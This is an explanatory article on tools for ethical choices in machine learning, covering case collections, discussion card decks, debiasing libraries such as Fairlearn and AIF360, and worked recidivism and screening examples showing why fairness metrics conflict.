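# Ethical dilemmas in machine learning: case collections, discussion toolkits and debiasing software

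## What are dilemma collections and discussion toolkits, and whom are they for?

Dilemma collections and discussion toolkits are aids for people who face ethical choices when building or deploying machine learning systems (programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote). A dilemma collection, or case collection, is a published set of written scenarios, real or fictional, for analysis or discussion. A discussion toolkit is a set of cards, a game, a worksheet or a checklist that structures a group's discussion of the ethics of a system. Developers can also use debiasing software, code libraries that measure differences in how a model treats groups of people and are designed to reduce them. The intended users are usually called "practitioners", which covers engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers.

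Recidivism prediction, which means estimating whether a defendant will offend again, is a common teaching example. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Value Cards*, rebuilt a prediction tool of this kind from the records of 3,000 defendants, half of them White and half African American, using data from the news organisation ProPublica. They trained a family of models that strike different balances between accuracy and errors, and put eight of them on cards. Suppose a team has to choose between these two:

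| | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all defendants | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, White | 5.7% | 28.9% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, African American | 15.1% | 35.6% |
| Gap between the groups | 9.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Reoffenders missed, White | 77.1% | 48.5% |
| Reoffenders missed, African American | 56.5% | 38.7% |
| Gap between the groups | 20.6 points | 9.8 points |

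Model 3 is right more often, but Model 4's errors fall more evenly on the two groups. (The gaps here are one group's rate minus the other's. The card for Model 3 lists smaller gaps, 7 and 9 points, which do not match its own group rates.) Model 4 also flags many more people. Among African American defendants who would not reoffend, it wrongly flags 35.6%, compared with 15.1% for Model 3. Choosing Model 4 for fairness would therefore more than double the wrongful flags in the group that already had more of them, but it would also miss fewer reoffenders in both groups.

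A case collection would give the team a story to consider alongside these numbers. *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019), a report from the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, contains a short fictional one. A court system adopts a recidivism algorithm that is accurate on average but wrongly flags black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. The algorithm is a trade secret, so defendants can hardly challenge the result, which matters to the team's choice but isn't covered in the table.

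*Value Cards* is a discussion toolkit. Besides the models, it has four persona cards: a judge who wants high accuracy, a defendant who wants few wrongful flags, a community member who wants few missed reoffenders, and a fairness advocate who wants small gaps between groups. With only these two models to choose from, the judge and the defendant would favour Model 3 and the other two would favour Model 4, so participants have to debate which model to use.

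Debiasing software would help with the table. Libraries such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 help developers measure and reduce unfair differences. Shen and colleagues generated their models partly with a technique that also underlies Fairlearn. The team could use such software to train a dozen more models between these two, but the team would still have to decide which gap matters most and how many extra wrongful flags to accept to close it. Researchers often call these libraries "fairness toolkits", as in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), so "toolkit" alone can mean either software or discussion cards.

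### Dilemmas and value conflicts

For the purposes of these tools, an ethical dilemma is a situation in which every available option gives up something there is good moral reason to protect. Philosophers use a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a genuine dilemma ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind fails the last condition, because protecting people from harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on demand. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between fighting the Germans and staying with his mother, is a harder case, though some would say he only needs to know whether his fighting would make any difference.

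Many disputes in machine learning projects are like Plato's case. A team that launches a recidivism model without comparing its errors across groups is ignoring a problem that has a right answer, which is comparing them, so it does not face a dilemma. Other disputes are like the student's case, if we read him as lacking a fact. For example, a team may disagree about how judges will use the score, and a trial run might settle the matter.

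The Nuffield Foundation report makes a similar distinction for technology. In a true dilemma, the values conflict in a way that better engineering can't resolve. In what the report calls a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from current technical limits or a shortage of time and money. For example, accuracy can conflict with transparency because the most accurate models tend to be complicated, but researchers are finding ways to explain models without making them less accurate. In a false dilemma, there is a third option, such as waiting. The choice between Models 3 and 4 has elements of all three. Better data might yield a model that beats both, and if nothing forces a launch this month, the team can decline to use either. Some conflict would still remain, because certain definitions of fairness are incompatible.

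A value conflict is broader and covers any case where serving one value makes it harder to serve another. In another of the report's fictional cases, a hospital short of money gives a company access to patient records in return for an algorithm that greatly improves diagnosis. Privacy conflicts with good medicine in this case, though not in general, because the algorithm needs a lot of data and nobody can predict how that data will later be used.

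### Error rates and fairness metrics

Arguments about fairness in prediction usually turn on a few ratios, and people confuse them easily. Suppose a model scores 100 defendants, 40 of whom go on to reoffend:

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome: 40 of 100, or 40%.
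- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct: 30 plus 45 of 100, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: 15 of 60, or 25%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses: 10 of 40, or 25%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 30 of 45, or about 67%.

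The same 15 people appear in two of these figures. They make up a quarter of the defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, which is the figure a defendant has reason to care about. They also make up a third of everyone the model flagged, which is more useful to a judge hearing a flagged defendant's case.

A fairness metric is a formula that compares results like these across groups, for instance by measuring the gap in false positive rates. The choice of metric matters because the ratios depend on one another and on the base rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) studies a commercial risk score called COMPAS, using data in which the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. The paper proves that when base rates differ, a score with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

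### From principles to tools

In the late 2010s governments, companies and research bodies published many statements of principle for AI, most of which called for some combination of fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. They gave engineers little help in putting these principles into practice. When a British parliamentary committee proposed that AI should "operate on principles of fairness", the Nuffield Foundation report objected that it was unclear what this would mean in practice, since a system often cannot satisfy every plausible definition of fairness at once. The Montréal Declaration of 2018 asked readers to interpret its principles consistently to prevent conflicts between them, but gave no method for doing so. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) lists later criticisms that the frameworks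 were too abstract, hard to interpret and of no use when principles conflicted.

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds on several earlier reviews of practical tools for AI ethics. In one of these, from 2019, Morley and colleagues sorted tools for developers by ethical principle and stage of development. They found many methods for explaining a model's outputs at the testing stage but very few tools for deployment, and most tools came with little advice on how to use them. Yet in a survey that the 2025 paper cites, nearly four in five technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues.

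Some critics think fairness formulas make the same mistake as ethical principles by giving a general answer when the right one depends on the case. In *A toolkit of dilemmas*, Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023) propose that practitioners instead work through written dilemmas, such as whether a project should start from the data already available or from a problem people need solved.

Many of the card decks derive from value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that brings human values into the design process from the start. Researchers have been developing it since the mid-1990s. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) count anything that matters to people in their lives as a value, but give most weight to moral concerns. Designers begin by asking whom a system affects. Direct stakeholders interact with the system, as a judge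 does with a risk score. Indirect stakeholders, such as defendants, their families and their neighbours, seldom or never use it but are affected by the results.

Designers then carry out three kinds of investigation, which they repeat and combine. In a conceptual investigation of the recidivism tool, they would ask what "fair" should mean in a bail hearing and who has a claim to be heard. In an empirical one, they would interview judges and defendants, or watch hearings. In a technical one, they would examine how the model's inputs and its threshold for "high risk" help or hurt the values identified in the other two. Friedman and colleagues, whose motto is "progress, not perfection", expect values to conflict within one person as well as between groups. They ask designers to work with these tensions, though they concede that the right balance is not obvious.

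One of the 14 methods in their survey is a deck, the Envisioning Cards. The original 2011 set had 32 cards in four suits (stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness), and a 2018 supplement added 13 cards on effects beyond a single human lifetime. In *Envisioning Cards*, Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024) merged the two into a second edition. Shen and colleagues name the deck as an inspiration for *Value Cards*.

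### Who the tools are for

Most current tools do not give indirect stakeholders the central place they have in value sensitive design. Kuehnert and colleagues gathered 226 tools for responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety in AI systems. They found some sign of validation for 82 of them, counting even hypothetical case studies. Of these, 78.0% address the work of developers and 53.7% that of designers, but only 18.3% address an organisation's leaders, 11.0% the end users and 9.8% the communities that a system affects. Coverage of the stages of work is also uneven, with 59.8% of the validated tools covering statistical modelling and 17.1% covering the early decision about whether the system is worth building. A court would therefore find far more help with Models 3 and 4 than with deciding whether to score defendants at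 all. These percentages cover only tools with a clearly stated user, because the review left out tools that named only "AI practitioners", which may have excluded some card decks.

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) closely read a smaller set of 27 AI ethics toolkits, both code and paper, and found the same tendency in how they describe the job. Most treated ethics as technical work for an individual technical practitioner, even when they also called for involving many kinds of people. Few explained how to bring those people in, or what an engineer should do when a manager disagrees. The researchers chose the toolkits for variety, not as a representative sample, so their result shows a common pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

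Students are the other large audience. Shen and colleagues tried *Value Cards* in a university computer science course, and Wong and colleagues excluded the deck from their sample because it was mainly for classrooms.

It is hard to know how many practitioners use these collections and toolkits. Sadek and colleagues narrowed their search to 21 toolkits that addressed technical practitioners and did not come from regulators. Only six showed signs of recent use, based on rough indicators such as search rankings and mentions in lists compiled by practitioners.

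### Noticing, reasoning and acting

A tool can be designed to make people notice an ethical issue, reason better about it, or act differently. Evidence that it does one is weak evidence that it does the others.

A project team has to notice an ethical problem before it can deal with it. A team that looks only at overall accuracy will choose Model 3 and never learn that it wrongly flags African American defendants at more than twice the rate of White ones. Decks of prompt cards are meant to help teams notice such problems. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) contains questions for technologists to consider early in the design of a system, before the main decisions are fixed. Researchers who test for this effect often use the term ethical sensitivity, which means the tendency to notice that a situation raises an ethical issue and to think through its consequences.

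A team starts reasoning once it has seen the two columns of numbers. Better reasoning might mean that its members can explain what each error rate measures, say whom each kind of mistake harms, and give a defendant's argument fairly before rejecting it. Almost all the learning objectives of *Value Cards* concern this kind of reasoning. Students should understand the metrics and their trade-offs, see why different perspectives matter, and be able to negotiate between them.

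Acting means changing something about the system or its use, such as deploying the other model, postponing the launch, or giving defendants a way to contest a score. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) treat such change as the purpose of the whole field, since responsible AI tools exist to influence the norms, decisions and daily practices of AI development. They use "effectiveness" only for a causal link between using a tool and getting the intended result, and distinguish it from usability, which is how easily the intended users can apply the tool.

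The three do not always occur together. Engineers may notice the gap in wrongful flags, discuss it well, and still ship Model 3 because the contract specifies accuracy. Or a legal department may order a switch to Model 4, which changes the product without anyone on the team having thought more about fairness. Users' favourable opinions of a tool, and even their intention to adopt it, are encouraging but do not show that it will change a design. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), participants who found a deck of value and harm cards more useful also tended to express a stronger intention to adopt the toolkit (a correlation of 0.37). One participant felt that it turned ethics from "a checkbox at the end" into a design constraint at the beginning.

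## What does debiasing software do, and which choices does it leave to people?

Developers can use debiasing software at three points: on the data before training, on the model during training, or on the model's output afterwards.

Suppose a court has records of 200 past defendants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. Half of Group A reoffended, and a fifth of Group B did. A risk model sorts them like this:

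| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 40 | 76 |

In both groups, 80% of the people flagged did reoffend, and the model missed 20% of the reoffenders. But the model wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in Group A who did not reoffend (20%), compared with only 4 of the 80 in Group B (5%).

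### Three points at which the software intervenes

Before training, a developer can change how much each record counts. One method is reweighing, which Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, class as a form of resampling. It gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight, which is the number of records expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the court's data, 70 of 200 defendants (35%) reoffended, so if group and outcome were unrelated, each group of 100 would have 35 reoffenders.

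| | Records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffended | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Group A, did not reoffend | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |
| Group B, reoffended | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Group B, did not reoffend | 80 | 65 | 0.81 |

With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%, and the learning algorithm no longer finds an overall link between group and reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the link came from. The code runs the same way regardless, but the weights partly correct the data if police arrest people in Group A for things they overlook in Group B, and distort the data if the records are accurate. Reweighing doesn't directly adjust error rates, so the team has to measure the false positive rates again after training.

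During training, the algorithm normally minimises a model's error. A developer can have it minimise error + η × gap instead, where the gap is a difference between groups and η (eta) is a number the developer sets. Models 3 and 4 from *Value Cards* illustrate the trade-off. Model 3 is wrong about 29.6% of defendants and Model 4 about 35.9%. With η at 1 and the gap measured in false positive rates, Model 3 has the lower score, at 29.6 + 9.4 = 39.0 against 35.9 + 6.7 = 42.6 for Model 4. If the developer measures the gap in false negative rates, Model 4 has the lower score, at 45.7 against 50.2. With false positive rates, η would have to exceed about 2.3 for Model 4 to score lower. Real training adjusts a model's internal parameters rather than choosing between two finished models, but the trade-off is the same.

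A developer can also set a hard limit, such as a gap of at most 7 points in false positive rates, which Model 4 meets and Model 3 does not. Fairlearn's main method of this kind trains an ordinary model many times. After each round, it reweights the training examples based on how much the models trained so far exceed the limit. Finally, it combines the models.

After training, a developer can leave the model alone and change the score at which it flags someone. In the court's case that means a higher threshold for Group A and a lower one for Group B. The result might look like this:

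| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 32 of 50 | 18 of 20 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 36% | 10% |
| Precision | 86% | 69% |

The false positive rates now match, but overall accuracy has fallen from 86% to 83.5%, and the two rates that matched before now differ.

Das and colleagues point out that methods of this type suit developers who cannot retrain the model, for instance because they rent it from another company. But separate thresholds require the court to know each defendant's group, and two people with the same score can then get different treatment. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines direct discrimination as treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected characteristic. A higher threshold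 for one race could well meet that definition. An even cruder method, in the EthicML library, flips predictions at random until the same share of each group is flagged, so chance decides the outcome for some defendants.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

Das and colleagues sort the metrics that compare groups into three families. In the notation below, Y is the real outcome, Ŷ the prediction and G the group; ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given". The figures are for the court's original model.

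| Family | What should match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (Ŷ ⊥ G) | Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Separation (Ŷ ⊥ G \| Y) | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| | False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sufficiency (Y ⊥ G \| Ŷ) | Reoffenders among the flagged | 80% | 80% |
| | Reoffenders among the unflagged | 20% | 5% |

The model doesn't fully satisfy any of them. It does have equal precision and equal false negative rates, but a short calculation shows that its false positive rates must therefore differ.

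Take a group of n people with base rate p. Of these, np will reoffend, and the model catches all but the share it misses (FNR), so it makes np × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Precision, which statisticians also call positive predictive value (PPV), is the correct share of all flags. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the n(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

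FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for the group with a 50% base rate and 0.25 for the group with a 20% base rate. The false positive rates must therefore be 20% and 5%, whatever model the court uses.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The base rates in her COMPAS data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, a score with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

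In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for risk scores that have not yet been turned into flags. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to get the same average score, x, in each group, and people who do not have it to get the same average score, y. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly.

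Both results assume that base rates differ between the groups, that predictions are sometimes wrong, and that the fairness measures must be exactly equal across groups. If no flag were ever wrong, the false positive rate would be zero in every group and the conflict would disappear. Both results also take the recorded outcomes as given. "Reoffended" usually means that police arrested the person again, so part of a gap in base rates may come from policing.

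Relaxing exact equality can narrow the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the court accepts a precision of 85% for Group A and 75% for Group B, with false negative rates of 25% and 15%. The false positive rates become about 13% and 7%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. These rates are consistent with the formula, but the court would still need a model that achieves them. When base rates are close, the gap is small even with exact equality. At base rates of 22% and 20%, the original precision and false negative rate give false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

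The theorem still allows some fairness in prediction. But a team whose groups have very different base rates will have to accept a sizeable gap between them on at least one measure of fairness, and should be able to say why it chose that measure.

### AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas

Aequitas, which began at the University of Chicago, is mainly an auditing tool. The user supplies a table with one row per person, containing the real outcome, the model's score and at least one attribute such as race or sex. A few lines of code then produce charts of the chosen error rates by group, according to the *Aequitas* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Aequitas also has a web version. A guide to *Aequitas* on Edwin Wenink's website lists its four steps: upload the data, choose the protected groups and a reference group, choose the metrics and how much disparity to tolerate, and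 read the report. With Group B as the reference, the court would learn that Group A's false positive rate is four times as high. Aequitas now also includes methods for reducing gaps, but only for yes-or-no predictions.

IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, is the broadest of the three, with about 70 metrics and methods for all three stages. The user specifies the protected attribute and which of its values count as "privileged" and "unprivileged", and can then compute metrics or apply a method. Reweighing, for example, returns the same dataset with new weights for training. In the package's introduction, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page, the developers acknowledge that users may be confused about which metrics and algorithms suit their case, and they offer separate guidance on choosing.

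Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. It follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, so its code looks familiar to most data scientists. The user passes in the real outcomes, the predictions and a column of group labels, and gets back a table with each metric for each group. To reduce a gap between groups, the user wraps an existing model in one of Fairlearn's methods and chooses a fairness constraint. One method, grid search, trains a series of models with different trade-offs for the user to compare.

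Some of these libraries are maintained more actively than others. According to a June 2026 comparison in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, Fairlearn's latest release was that month, Aequitas's was in February 2026 and AIF360's was in April 2024. A snapshot from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, shows two changes to AIF360's code in a year, out of 358 in its history. Yet people or automated systems were still downloading it more than 21,000 times a month, and LF AI & Data (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, included it in an April 2026 list of tools ready for immediate use. Python 3.11 is the only version that both AIF360 and the current Fairlearn list, so a team that wants to use both has little choice of setup.

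Smaller projects are less likely to stay active. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 fairness tools on GitHub and classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, although these percentages fit 59 projects better than 61. The labels are estimates because a statistical classifier assigned them. Just over half of the projects went inactive within three years.

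None of the three libraries does much for generative models. Their metrics require a prediction that is right or wrong about a person, which a chatbot's answer seldom is. Fairlearn's maintainers write that they have not yet looked at text or image data, though developers can use the metrics on any classifier, including one that sorts text. The draft change list for Fairlearn v0.14.0 contains compatibility updates and fixes.

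Developers have built separate tools for language models. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a package from the American health company CVS that tests a model on the prompts a particular product will use. In the example code in *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), the package collects 25 responses to each prompt and scores them for toxicity and stereotypes. It also creates pairs of prompts that differ only in words referring to a group, such as "he" and "she", and compares the responses. Oracle added a check to its Guardian AI library for whether a model is more toxic about one group than another (*Release Notes*, 2025). *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) combines tools for measuring and reducing bias in language models in one library, because the existing tools had incompatible interfaces and required different kinds of access to the model.

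### The choices that remain

Users of every one of these libraries must specify which groups to compare. The law only partly settles that choice. Leslie and colleagues list the characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act, including age, disability, race and sex, alongside the longer list in the European Convention on Human Rights, which adds language, political opinion and property. Poor defendants would therefore count as a protected group under the European list but not the British one. Groups also contain smaller groups. Das and colleagues imagine a university that admits equal shares of two populations, but nearly all the students admitted from one population come from a single high school. Comparing only the two populations would not reveal this. A team can also compare only the groups it has recorded, which rules out race in some countries.

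When the team chooses a metric, it decides whether to put the wrongly flagged defendant's complaint or the worried neighbour's first. It also has to decide whether the outcome in the data should be the standard. Fairlearn's maintainers give the example of a company that trains a hiring model on its own staff evaluations. If biased managers gave women worse reviews, the model can underrate women and still do well on any metric based on error rates, because it predicts those reviews accurately.

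A library can show the possible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, but people have to choose among them. Das and colleagues reproduce code from a credit-scoring project that trains a model with eight values of η, from 1 to 150, and someone must then choose one. They must also decide whether to accept a smaller gap if it comes from making things worse for people, as it does with Model 4 in *Value Cards*, which narrows the gap in wrongful flags. Researchers call this levelling down, and Oracle changed its library in 2024 to avoid such solutions. The software now has one answer built in as a sensible default, but a team could reasonably decide otherwise, for example because Model 4 misses fewer reoffenders.

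Finally, the software assumes there will be a model. *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (Balayn, 2023) distinguishes harms caused by a system's outputs from those caused by its purpose or by how people built it. Comparing error rates can reveal the first kind, but it can't settle whether a court should score defendants in the first place or whether the court obtained their data properly.

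### Does the software draw the boundary in the wrong place?

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi generalized this worry in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Programmers manage complexity through abstraction, treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that this fails when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole social arrangement, including the people and institutions that use the model. They describe five "traps" that people fall into when they leave out too much of that arrangement.

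The framing trap is to leave out parts of the system that affect the result. A risk score may have equal error rates across groups, but if judges follow high scores for one group and overrule them for another, the sentences will be unequal. The portability trap is to move a tool to a setting where it no longer fits, such as from bail decisions to hiring, where a wrongful flag has different consequences. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. A defendant may find a decision unfair because he had no chance to contest it, which error rates don't measure.

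The other two traps are the ripple effect and solutionism. The ripple effect is the change in people's behavior when a score is introduced. For example, judges may defer to the score or stop giving their own reasons. Solutionism is the assumption that the remedy must be technical, when a court might reduce reoffending more by paying for drug treatment.

These are good reasons to distrust a team that reports only an error-rate gap, but weaker reasons to skip the measurement. ProPublica's reporters uncovered the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS by comparing the scores of thousands of defendants with their later records. Balayn also cites audits of facial analysis software that found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. People in a design meeting might have raised either problem as a possibility, but they could not have shown that it existed or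 how large it was. Measurement is also the way to find out whether a plausible remedy worked. Deleting race from the data, for example, easily reassures people, but other columns, such as American postcodes, often carry the same information.

Measurement can miss errors that affect people left out of the data. In one of Balayn's examples, a developer building a system to allocate welfare benefits deletes records with missing values and unintentionally removes much of one population. The model then makes more mistakes about those people. An audit could catch this only if enough of them remain in the test data, and the same cleaning step may have removed them from there too.

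The two positions can be combined. Selbst and colleagues object to examining only the model, but a team can compare its error rates and then study how judges use its scores. Fairlearn's maintainers have adopted much of the criticism. They call fairness a sociotechnical problem, warn that their methods address only the kinds of unfairness their metrics can quantify, and tell users to check after launch whether people have changed their behaviour in response to the model. The remaining question is whether practitioners use the libraries with these limits in mind.

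### How practitioners use the software

Much of the publicly visible use of debiasing software is for learning. Das and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for projects using any of 13 fairness libraries, found 1,885 candidates, and kept 204 that called one. About 71% of these were for learning and exploration, such as tutorials and toy examples. Only 60 addressed a real application, most often monitoring services and credit approval. The researchers excluded real applications with a single contributor, which raises the share of learning projects, and companies' private code does not appear on GitHub. But some of the 204 hardly count as use. One project imported Google's Fairness Indicators only for a data-conversion function unrelated to fairness.

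They also collected 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' own GitHub pages. Users reported bugs and installation trouble, but they also often asked which method to use and how to check that it had worked, and they struggled to work out what fairness meant in their case. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a "documentation debt" in the best-known libraries, where readers need advanced knowledge to deduce basic features of some methods. *Bita* (2025), which presents a chat assistant for fairness testing, attributes limited adoption partly to broken dependencies and to tools that require a high level of expertise. Much of the published research is also far from industrial use. Of 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), 68 offered a software tool, but most of the 95 were purely academic.

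In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh examined how well the software suited its users. They compared six toolkits and consulted practitioners through a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey. AIF360 and Fairlearn ranked among the most useful and best documented, but practitioners wanted tools that fitted more easily into their existing work. Because Lee and Singh relied on what people told them about the tools, their study could not show how people use them in practice.

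Wesley Deng and colleagues, including Lee and Singh, observed that directly in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. They recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness library. Forty-one responded, and 11 finished the study. Each first built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring, using about 650 records. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored AIF360 and Fairlearn, picked one and applied it, saying aloud what they were thinking.

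Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes, and none considered that other columns might reveal the same information. They made this mistake while preparing the problem, so the libraries did not cause it, but the documentation has to correct it.

The libraries seem to have changed how some participants framed the task. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category once they saw that both libraries supported categories better. If the aim is to distribute tutoring, the switch loses useful information, because a category such as pass or fail hides how far behind a student is. Most participants copied their code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute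 would imply. This looks like the formalism trap, although the hour-long session may have encouraged shortcuts. All the participants were also beginners with the libraries, and there was no comparison group working without them.

In a separate survey, 56 practitioners completed at least one section and 21 completed all of them, so the number of respondents varies by question. Of 39 respondents, 32 said they would explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts, which fits the many tutorials on GitHub. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Fourteen of 24 would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and 22 of 24 considered stakeholder demand important in deciding whether to test at all. Deng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online communities interested in machine learning fairness, so practitioners in general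 may be less engaged with fairness than these respondents.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Agathe Balayn, Mireia Yurrita, Jie Yang and Ujwal Gadiraju asked whether the software encourages a "checkbox culture". They gave 30 practitioners with varied backgrounds a model to develop and analysed how each described handling possible harms, with and without fairness toolkits. They concluded that toolkits can have both good and bad effects on practice, and that much depends on the practitioners and their organisations. The study was qualitative, so it identifies ways a toolkit can help or mislead but not how often each occurs.

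## Which three dilemmas does "A toolkit of dilemmas" put to practitioners?

In their four-page paper "A toolkit of dilemmas", Domínguez Hernández and Galanos set out three dilemmas about data for a team of practitioners to reason through in its own project. The method requires no software or fairness metric. They presented the paper at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2022 and posted it online in March 2023.

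| Dilemma | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Let the available data define the problem | Define the problem, then decide what data to collect |
| Scale | Use general data that can serve many settings | Use data specific to one setting |
| Epistemic (about knowledge) | Trust objective measurement | Question the measurement and the social assumptions behind it |

The dilemmas come partly from the two researchers' work alongside practitioners and partly from science and technology studies, a field that examines how social conditions shape technical knowledge. Scholars in that field stress that someone always decides what to record, in which categories and for what purpose. A fairness metric computed from the records depends on those decisions.

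One of Domínguez Hernández's own collaborations shows how such choices come up in practice. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes about eight months of regular meetings between two social scientists and two data scientists. The data scientists were building a model to detect misinformation on Twitter, and the group went through each step together, looking for decisions that could have been made differently.

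### A constructed example: breast cancer screening

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos mention breast cancer screening as an area where records that list only binary sex cause problems. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A hospital invites patients for breast cancer screening if they are in the right age range and their record says "F". It wants a model that estimates each patient's risk, so that it can choose more accurately whom to invite. It has five years of records on 400,000 patients, 2,000 of whom had breast cancer. Suppose 1,000 of the patients are transgender and four of those had breast cancer. The team building the model can't see this, because the only relevant field in the records is F or M.

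That letter is a poor guide to these patients' risk. A trans man recorded as "M" may still have breast tissue, and a trans woman who takes oestrogen develops it however she is recorded. A model trained on the records will learn to associate "M" with almost no risk, so the hospital will not invite these patients.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. If the model missed all four of these cancers instead of none, the overall share of missed cancers would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Debiasing software could not compare transgender patients with others either, because the records don't identify them.

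### Opportunity: which comes first, the data or the problem?

Most teams have good reasons to start from the data they already have. It is cheap, they can begin work at once, and other researchers have often used it, which makes results easy to compare. For these reasons, the misinformation team chose Twitter posts and fact-checkers' verdicts collected by Google.

The disadvantage is that the data can change which question the team is able to answer. Fact-checkers spend much of their effort on false claims, so about 95% of the roughly 13,000 claims in the team's dataset were misinformation. A model that labelled every claim false would have been right about 95% of the time, so the team reported results for true and false claims separately. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that models trained on such data are better at recognising debunked claims than at confirming true ones. The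 team had wanted to know whether a claim was true, but its data were better suited to detecting whether a claim resembled one that had already been debunked. Adding articles from trusted news outlets would have balanced the dataset, but the team decided against it because the model might have learned to distinguish between the two sources instead of between true and false claims.

If the hospital starts from its records, it will look for patients who resemble those in whom it found cancer. Starting from the problem means asking who is at risk and not being screened. To find out, the hospital would have to ask patients whether they have breast tissue, take hormones or have had chest surgery. These facts bear directly on risk, and the letter was only a rough substitute for them.

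But collecting new data takes time and money, and a record of someone's gender history can hurt that person if it leaks. At four cancers every five years among transgender patients, the hospital would also need 25 years to record 20 cases, which is still very few for training or testing a model.

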